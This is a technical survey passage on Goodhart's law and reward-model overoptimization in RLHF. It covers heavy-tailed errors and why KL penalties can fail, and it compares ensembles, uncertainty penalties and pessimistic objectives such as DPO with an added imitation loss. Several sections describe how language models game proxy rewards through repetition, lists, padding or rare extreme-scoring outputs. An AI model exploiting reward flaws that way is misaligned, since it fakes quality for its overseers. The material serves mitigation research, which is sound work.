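Suppose half of a language model's responses are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. A response that scores 10 is either good, with an error of 9, or bad, with an error of 10. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that it is good are the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10. The table compares three error distributions, all with mean 0 and variance 3.

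| Score | Good responses, normal noise | Good responses, two-sided exponential noise | Good responses, Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 69% | 64% |
| 3 | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| 5 | 82% | 69% | 68% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 51% |

With normal noise, an error of 9 is 24 times as likely as an error of 10, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of quality. With exponential noise, each extra unit makes an error 2.3 times less likely, so selecting for scores above 1 brings no further improvement. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom produces extreme values much more often. An error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and an error of 99 is hardly more likely than an error of 100. At very high scores, good and bad responses are therefore about equally common, as they were before selection.

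Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed, so the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. In the example, a developer who checked only responses with scores of 1 to 3 would prefer the heavy-tailed proxy to the normal one, even though the heavy-tailed proxy fails under harder selection. It also makes extreme scores easier to reach, with about 1 response in 800 scoring above 10, compared with 1 in 19 million under normal noise.

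In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. They assume that the true value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and prove that, as selection gets stronger, its average rises and then levels off if the error is exponentially distributed. If the error follows a power law (large errors become rarer only as a power of their size), the average rises and then falls back to where it would be without selection.

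If errors follow a power law, the proxy can rank the best-looking options in the wrong order. Errors above a high threshold exceed it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose the density of errors falls as the error to the power −3.5, and an option passes if its proxy score is at least 10. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its score averages 16.7 when it does. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and its score averages 16.0 when it passes, so the worse option has the higher average score.

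A heavy-tailed error does no such harm if the true value has an even heavier tail, because the highest scores then come from exceptionally good options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on selection. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it may be unsafe to select more narrowly than about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. In one of their own examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, it would stop selection at the top 1 in 256, but the harm begins only around the top 1 in 4 million.

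*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which grew out of forum posts from 2023, proved similar results for a wider class of distributions. The results concern the average true value of all options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises indefinitely. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, this average approaches the average across all options. If the tail of the error is instead lighter than every exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit.

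The proof of the heavy-tailed result divides the possible true values into four ranges: very low, ordinary, moderately high, and near or above the threshold. Very low values are rare and need an even larger error to reach the threshold. A moderately high value combined with a moderately high error is less likely than a single extreme error. True values near the threshold are rarer than errors of that size. Almost all the selected options therefore have ordinary true values, and in that range the tail of the error is so flat that better options are barely more likely to reach the threshold than worse ones.

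"Catastrophic" here means that the average true value falls back to where it was before selection. It does not fall further, because the error in this model is independent of the true value.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

How well the KL penalty in RLHF protects against reward model errors also depends on the tails.

If true value and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β raises the average of each by 1/β. With β = 0.5, the average score rises by 4, of which 2 is true value, and the KL divergence is 4. With β = 0.25, average true value rises by 4. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise average true value without limit.

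With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can earn a high average reward while hardly differing from the reference model, by giving ordinary responses nearly all the time and an extremely high-scoring one very occasionally. Suppose the reference model's scores follow the same Student's t distribution as before and extreme scores come entirely from error. A new policy raises the probability of scoring above t to 2/t and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of responses unchanged. Responses above t score about 1.5t on average, so the average score rises from 0 to about 3 for any large t.

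| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 3 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 0.0036 |

The true value does not improve in any row, yet the penalty becomes negligible. If the scores were normal with the same variance, any policy with an average score of 3 would have a KL divergence of at least 1.5. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

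The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the example, the reference model scores above 1,000 about once in 900 million responses, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would hardly ever encounter one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the problem, but it can distort the goal if the true value is heavy-tailed too. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

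### Measurements on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or word fragments), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal for Pythia on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's results on random text were ambiguous.

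Random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also used a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and was extraordinarily improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The gains in the table above require far less KL divergence per unit of reward.

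The evidence therefore favors a light-tailed total score in these two models, but only suggests that the error is light-tailed as well. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and reward models trained in other ways might behave differently.

According to the theory, overoptimization should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true value. But Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had observed it in experiments with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, although they do not rule out heavy tails in Gao's models.

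Dependence between error and true value can limit the gain from selection even when errors are small and unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. If every option had such errors, harder selection would raise the average true value without limit. Removing the errors from options outside the −1 to 1 range makes the proxy more accurate, but then only options inside the range can get a large upward error, so selection for very high scores picks them almost exclusively. The average true value of the selected options tends to 1, the highest true value that still has errors, rather than to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. With either limit, the gain from harder selection stops.

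El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Measuring the variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly its recommendations change users' preferences, which is a shared error rather than noise. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best setting had a true score of 56,539.

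### Whether Bayesian uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law

When designers forbid something harmful that an AI system is about to do, the system may treat the ban as one more rule and do almost the same thing in a form the rule doesn't cover. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposed that the system should instead treat the ban as evidence about what its designers want, and should allow for people overlooking cases and being overconfident. If designers represent all this uncertainty properly, he argued, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all."

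Yudkowsky had already described how such uncertainty could disappear too early. Suppose designers define human values with a slightly wrong formula about human brains. A system with little information about brains is unsure what the formula recommends, so it takes people's objections into account. Once it has studied brains thoroughly, it can tell exactly what the formula recommends, perhaps giving everyone heroin. Objections then provide no further information about the formula, even though it still differs from what people value.

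In *Robust Delegation*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) made a narrower claim than Armstrong's, that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. Demski (2019) withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* seven months later. He wrote that if an agent's prior is wrong, its posterior mean can be predictably too high in reality, even though it cannot be predictably too high according to that prior.

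Demski argued that the agent needs to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. Suppose that true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1 in an agent's model, but the noise really has a standard deviation of 2. The agent keeps half of each estimate when it should keep a fifth, so true values average only 40% of its forecasts. If its model does not allow for any other noise level, it will keep making this error however many results fall short. A forecaster who compares past forecasts with results can learn to multiply them by 0.4. But this correction is only as good as the record of past results, which may not cover options more extreme than any tried before.

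Bayesian guarantees usually depend on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski doubts that this assumption can hold for an agent that is a small part of a much more complicated world. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post had argued similarly years earlier that the universe will always be more complex than any model of it. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group that studied milder forms of optimization, asks what kind of knowledge would make maximizing expected utility the wrong procedure. It treats the procedure as right when the agent's beliefs are well calibrated.

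Even a true hypothesis may have little influence on the decision. In the comments on his post, Demski imagined a system that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. Suppose it has enough wire for 100 staples or 101 paperclips. If value is proportional to the number of objects, making only paperclips has an expected value of 50.5, and dividing the wire equally has an expected value of 50.25. The system therefore makes no staples, even if staples are the true goal. Demski concluded that a goal may need a probability above one half to be sure of influencing the decision.

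Armstrong replied that this is true only when value is roughly proportional to resources. If value falls steeply when something important runs out, the system has good reason to protect every candidate goal. Suppose the value of each goal is the square root of the number of objects made for it. Making only paperclips has an expected value of about 5.0, and dividing the wire has an expected value of about 7.1, so the system makes both. Uncertainty alone therefore does not guarantee a compromise, as Demski argued, but it can produce one when combined with steep losses, as Armstrong showed.

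Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. In his own research, he defines the correct preferences as what a specified process constructs from observations of people, so they are among the hypotheses by definition. The Bayesian argument is therefore valid for those preferences, but people may still object to them. He also argued that designers do not have to foresee every problem, as long as the system would recognize problems when they arose.

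Demski thought that an agent probably needs some randomness in its choices to handle adversarial Goodhart. He pointed to quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the top 10% of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all the ordinary options, which limits how often the agent can choose a rare option that it has badly misjudged. Demski liked that greater confidence in the estimates justifies narrower selection, whereas an agent that maximizes expected value always selects as narrowly as it can.

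Armstrong conceded that it was unclear whether extra information about human values could remove the problem completely. Demski suggested that hypotheses learned from the same data might agree so often that an agent could hardly satisfy some while badly failing the others, but he doubted this would be enough. If the data contain a common error, all the hypotheses may share it.

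## Reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties since 2022

Developers can test Demski's worry about hypotheses that share an error by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Most of these tests build on experiments in which three OpenAI researchers measured what happens when a language model optimizes against a single reward model.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because detecting small changes in quality takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking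 the gold reward.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one. The gold reward, counted from its starting level, closely followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b (α and β in the paper) are constants fitted to the data.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of possible responses that score lower than a given one. A random response is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, and ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, so the result is

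ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, but a language model can produce the same response twice, so in practice it gives an upper bound. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks and overoptimization begins at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt.

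One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold reward is therefore also an imperfect measure, and the experiment cannot detect its errors.

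### How much of the gap is noise

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart's law. In an appendix, they prove the shrinkage formula for normal noise but don't mention its history in statistics or decision analysis. They point out that if such noise were the only problem, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward.

In the earlier example, where true values and noise are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at a distance d has an average score of 2d and an average true value of d. Both curves are straight lines, and their slopes differ because of the noise. Gao and colleagues accordingly attributed the gap between the proxy's slope and a to regressional Goodhart. They attributed the downward bend, b, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

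This is an interpretation, because the proxy scores were only roughly linear in d and no experiment separated the two causes. The bend could also come from noise that is larger for unusual responses. Developers could detect such noise because several reward models would disagree about those responses, but they could not detect a mistake that all the models shared.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size, while *b* fell as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. A proxy trained for one pass on 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

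The language model's size mattered less. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

They also calculated the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh comparisons after each of k equal stages. If a and b stay the same across stages and the distances add up, the total is k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)), which exceeds the single-stage result by b × d × ln k. Retraining reduces the curve's bend but doesn't change the part attributed to noise.

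*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far developers should optimize as the number of comparisons grows.

### Combining several scores

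An ensemble gives each response several scores, which researchers have mostly combined by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
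| B: bad, overrated by one model | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| C: bad, overrated by all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Between A and B, the mean chooses B, while the two pessimistic rules choose A. All three rules prefer C to both.

The lowest score and the variance penalty resemble the lower confidence bounds of offline reinforcement learning, but they use disagreement between models instead of a margin calculated from the number of trials. Disagreement comes with no guarantee, and five scores measure it poorly. If the noise is normally distributed, their standard deviation is typically off by about a third, so a search over many responses will find some on which the models agree by chance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules as limits or approximations of one formula.

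### Ensembles with synthetic labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules in a setup like Gao's. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxies had 44 million each, and the gold model had 7 billion. Human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

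The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones (70% in the abstract). With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not.

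In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the gold reward. Ensembles of four or five members worked better than ensembles of three, and the exact value of λ made little difference.

With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the language model optimized their mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean had therefore led the language model toward responses on which the reward models disagreed.

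All five ensemble members learned from the same comparisons, including the same reversed labels, and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Their disagreement therefore leaves out some of the noise, because a new set of comparisons would have had different labels reversed. The design also excludes any bias in human judgement, since the gold model both supplied the labels and checked the results.

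### Pretraining seeds and shared mistakes

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons and a more varied ensemble. Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The researchers pretrained five such language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

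Reward model scores have no natural zero, so one model could add 5 to its score for every response to a prompt and would then never supply the lowest score. To prevent this, training included a small penalty that kept the scores in each pair close to zero on average.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on responses selected using one of them. With the largest models, a random summary of a Reddit post scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 on the model used to select it, 2.63 on models that shared its pretraining, and 2.35 on models with different pretraining.

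These figures measure the winner's curse directly. The excess is 0.53 when measured with models whose pretraining differs from that of the model that made the selection, but only 0.25 with models that share its pretraining, because they repeat many of its mistakes. Across the three sizes and two tasks, at the largest n for each task, the excess measured with shared pretraining was 27% to 59% of the excess measured with different pretraining. Even 0.53 is probably too low, because all 25 models were trained on the same human comparisons.

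The researchers built some ensembles from five models that shared one pretraining run, and others from models that were each pretrained separately. They then used a larger reward model to compare the selected responses with the original language model's output. The table shows how often the selected response won with the largest reward models.

| Rule for choosing | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
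|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, lowest score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Here the mean did better than the pessimistic rules, whereas Coste and colleagues found that it could fail. The number of responses may explain the difference, because a response that one model greatly overrates is much more likely to appear among their 12,500 candidates than among the 64 used here.

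Reinforcement learning moves the language model much further from its starting point, and the type of ensemble mattered more there. These are the gold rewards for assistant replies with the smallest reward models, as Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Same pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
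| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Varied pretraining delayed and reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the gold reward from the varied ensemble was still rising at a penalty of 0.01.

The model that supplied the gold reward was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was used to check. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, another language model, which had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the results. Its judgments showed more cases in which further optimization made the responses worse.

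Some mistakes appeared in every member of the varied ensemble. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Ensembles helped little when the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead. Summaries then became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

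Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The list replies resemble response C in the table of hypothetical scores. A stronger penalty on disagreement would not have rejected that response.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

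Five full reward models take five times the memory of one. The alternative that uses the least memory gives each member its own final layer and shares the rest of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) combines this design with the lowest-score rule. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets the members differ more. It freezes the original network and trains a small correction to each of several large weight matrices. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), LoRA ensembles did about as well as full ensembles in best-of-n, while separate final layers helped only a little.

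Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar, so they added a term to the training loss that encourages the members' weight corrections to point in different directions. The five members' trainable parameters together equalled 1.25% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The language model's reward was the average of the members' scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

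One argument for uncertainty penalties is that a KL penalty alone gives weak protection against some bad responses. Suppose the reference model produces a bad response once in 1,000 samples and the current model produces it once in 2,000. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to the reference model's is −0.69, so the KL penalty becomes a small bonus, even if the reward model badly overrates the response. An uncertainty penalty can still lower the reward if the ensemble members give the response different scores.

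In their summarization experiment, optimizing the ensemble's mean led to clear overoptimization, and the uncertainty penalty eliminated it. The penalized model had a lower proxy reward but a higher gold reward. It also did better than ordinary RLHF at answering questions, although the gold model in that test had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to check. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty may also discourage good responses that are unusual.

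In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. After ordinary training with LoRA, they approximate the posterior distribution of the trained weights with a normal distribution, which is wide in directions that the preference comparisons barely constrain. They then calculate the variance of each response's score under that distribution and subtract a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the score.

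In one example of extreme overoptimization, a language model repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" and earned a proxy score of 7.1 but a gold score of −0.9. Tests of the penalty used best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and a small reward model of 70 million parameters. The penalty led to higher gold rewards than the same model without it, and combining it with an ensemble improved the results further.

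This kind of uncertainty estimate grows as responses become more unusual, but it depends on the reward model having the right form. If a reward model gives 0.5 points per unit of length, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response of length 10 scores 5 with a standard deviation of 1. But if length stops helping after 2 units, the response is worth only 1, four standard deviations lower.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the last layer of an existing reward model, so developers don't have to train an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the features the network learned in pretraining.

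Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, combine several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The result takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. Yang and colleagues describe it as outperforming ordinary ensembles, but it provides no measure of disagreement among the models. The original models also share their pretraining, so averaging cannot remove mistakes that come from it.

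### Whether disagreement predicts error

An uncertainty penalty can target the right responses only if ensemble members tend to disagree more where the reward is more wrong. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested this in 2022 with reward models trained on resampled comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that disagreement was only weakly related to error. Using disagreement to choose which responses people should compare next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members' shared pretraining, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining.

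Zhai and colleagues found that disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, but then did little to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimized models. Disagreement in their more varied ensemble kept rising as training continued. But KL divergence also rises during training, so disagreement is useful mainly if it separates good responses from bad ones at the same KL divergence.

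They also measured calibration, or how closely a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. The calibration error of their larger reward model, where zero is perfect, fell only from 0.515 to 0.485. This error is measured on predicted preferences, so it does not show whether the ensemble's members disagree most when they are wrong.

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 give good evidence that averaging several reward models improves results, and that varying the models' pretraining improves them further. The evidence that agreement among the models means a score is right is much weaker. The reward models used for optimization had at most 7 billion parameters, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for current systems.

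By 2025, ensembles were a standard baseline for newer methods, including those in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a method by Lou and colleagues that separates randomness in people's judgements from the reward model's own uncertainty, and reports that it improved results on a standard test of reward models.

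In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), training with WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking still made biased responses more common. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when training later continued on new responses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests a more varied group of judges on grade-school math problems, which have known answers and so need no gold reward model. Four language models from different developers, including the model being trained, judged each solution, and the reward was their average confidence that it was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average confidence kept rising. The experiment did not try a pessimistic rule, such as taking the lowest of the four scores, which might have worked better unless all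 four judges overrated the same wrong answers.

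## Pessimistic objectives and best-of-n selection, 2023 to 2026

The ensemble experiments showed that pessimism helps in some cases, but they did not establish when it is guaranteed to help. Jin, Yang and Wang had already proved that a pessimistic policy learned from records of actions and rewards does nearly as well as the best policy if those records cover the best policy. Human preference data are harder to learn from because they contain no rewards, only people's choices between pairs of responses.

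### When the most likely reward model picks a bad response

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extended the offline argument to comparisons. The paper assumes that a response's true value is a weighted sum of d known features, as if developers trained only the last layer of a reward model. The usual training rule, maximum likelihood, finds the weights that make people's choices most probable. These weights become accurate in every direction that the comparisons test often, but a policy that picks the highest score can still fail, however many comparisons there are.

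The example has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. People compare responses A and B n − 1 times, and responses B and C once.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True value | Score if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

C is better than B by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model people still prefer B 27% of the time. If they do, the only evidence about the first feature is favorable, so maximum likelihood gives that feature the largest weight allowed. The policy then picks A instead of D and loses one point. Comparing A with B more often doesn't help, because both have the first feature. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 for any n.

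The pessimistic version keeps all the weights that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the most likely weights. It values each policy by the lowest average reward any of these weights give it, and picks the policy with the highest value. With high probability the true weights are among those kept, so A and B cannot be valued above −0.9 and −1, respectively. C is always worth 0 because it has neither feature. The value of D approaches 0.1 as n grows, so the policy eventually picks D.

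The data cover D even though nobody compared it with anything, because D differs from C in the same way that A differs from B. Coverage here depends on which features the comparisons test rather than which responses people have seen.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

C × √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) × K.

K is large if the best policy's features lie in directions that few comparisons tested. In the example, K is about 1 for D and about √n for A, so the uncertainty about D shrinks with more data while the uncertainty about A does not. The constant C grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because people almost always choose the much better of two responses, and their choices then show little about how much better it is. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so developers must also measure features relative to a reference point. Zhu and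 colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data.

They also proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same limit on K. Xiao and colleagues had found that optimistic rules and raw averages are also nearly optimal in the worst case, but their worst case includes problems where the data barely cover the best action. Limiting K excludes those problems, and maximum likelihood then does much worse than pessimism.

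The guarantee is weaker for real reward models. If the reward is not linear in known features, the bound on the estimation error contains a term that remains even with unlimited data. Developers also cannot list all the neural networks that fit a set of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore point to cruder substitutes, including the penalty for moving away from the original model that OpenAI used in InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They regard their analysis as a theoretical reason for such penalties.

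This kind of penalty does not reproduce the pessimistic rule. Suppose the reference model gives all four responses equally often and B won its comparison with C. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the trained model would still give A or B about 80% of the time.

### A supervised loss that acts as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a pessimistic rule that developers can apply to a neural network. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Solving for the score gives

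score = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses, so developers can adjust the language model's probabilities directly until they fit people's choices.

This leaves responses outside the data almost unconstrained. In an example from Liu and colleagues, responses a, b and c have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a beat b.

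| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| A possible result of DPO | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| With the added supervised loss | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it is at its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a does not. The remaining probability can go to a response c that nobody evaluated. Adding a loss of −ln(probability of a) prevents this, because the total loss is then at its minimum only when a has all the probability.

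Liu and colleagues derive the added loss from a game between the language model and an adversary that chooses the reward model. The language model tries to maximize its average reward. The adversary minimizes the reward model's error on the comparisons plus a multiple of the language model's average reward, measured relative to a baseline such as the preferred responses in the data. It can lower the reward of responses that the comparisons barely cover without adding much error, but lowering the reward of a response that people consistently preferred would increase the error.

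Under mild conditions, the game has the same solution if the reward model is chosen first. For any reward model, the best policy then earns β ln Z after the KL penalty, where Z is the constant that rescales the probabilities. By the formula for the score, the baseline's average reward is

β × average of ln(new probability / reference probability) + β ln Z,

with the average taken over the baseline's responses. Subtracting it from β ln Z cancels the constant. What remains, apart from terms that training cannot change, is −β times the average log probability of the baseline responses. Minimizing it is ordinary supervised training on those responses, so the practical method simply adds an imitation loss to DPO's loss.

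The guarantee for the original game compares the trained policy with any other policy. With N comparisons, the trained policy falls short by at most an amount of order

C² × √(complexity of the reward models / N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. C measures how well the comparisons cover the other policy's responses, and it is larger when they cover them poorly. If C doubles, the bound quadruples, and it takes 16 times as many comparisons to bring it back down. The reward models need not be linear, but one of them must be the true reward. The theorem therefore does not apply if people's judgements share an error.

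Liu and colleagues tested their method on two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models and report better results than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks. The method also largely prevented a known side effect of DPO, in which the preferred responses become less likely during training. Adjusting DPO's KL setting could not prevent this, because it changes only how strongly each comparison affects the model, while the imitation loss also changes the direction of the adjustment.

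The added loss protects against responses that nobody compared, but not against noise in the comparisons. If the one person in the example had mistakenly preferred b, the model would learn to give b every time. The model also avoids c only because c is untested, so it would avoid c even if c were the best of the three.

### Chi-squared penalties and the harm from large n

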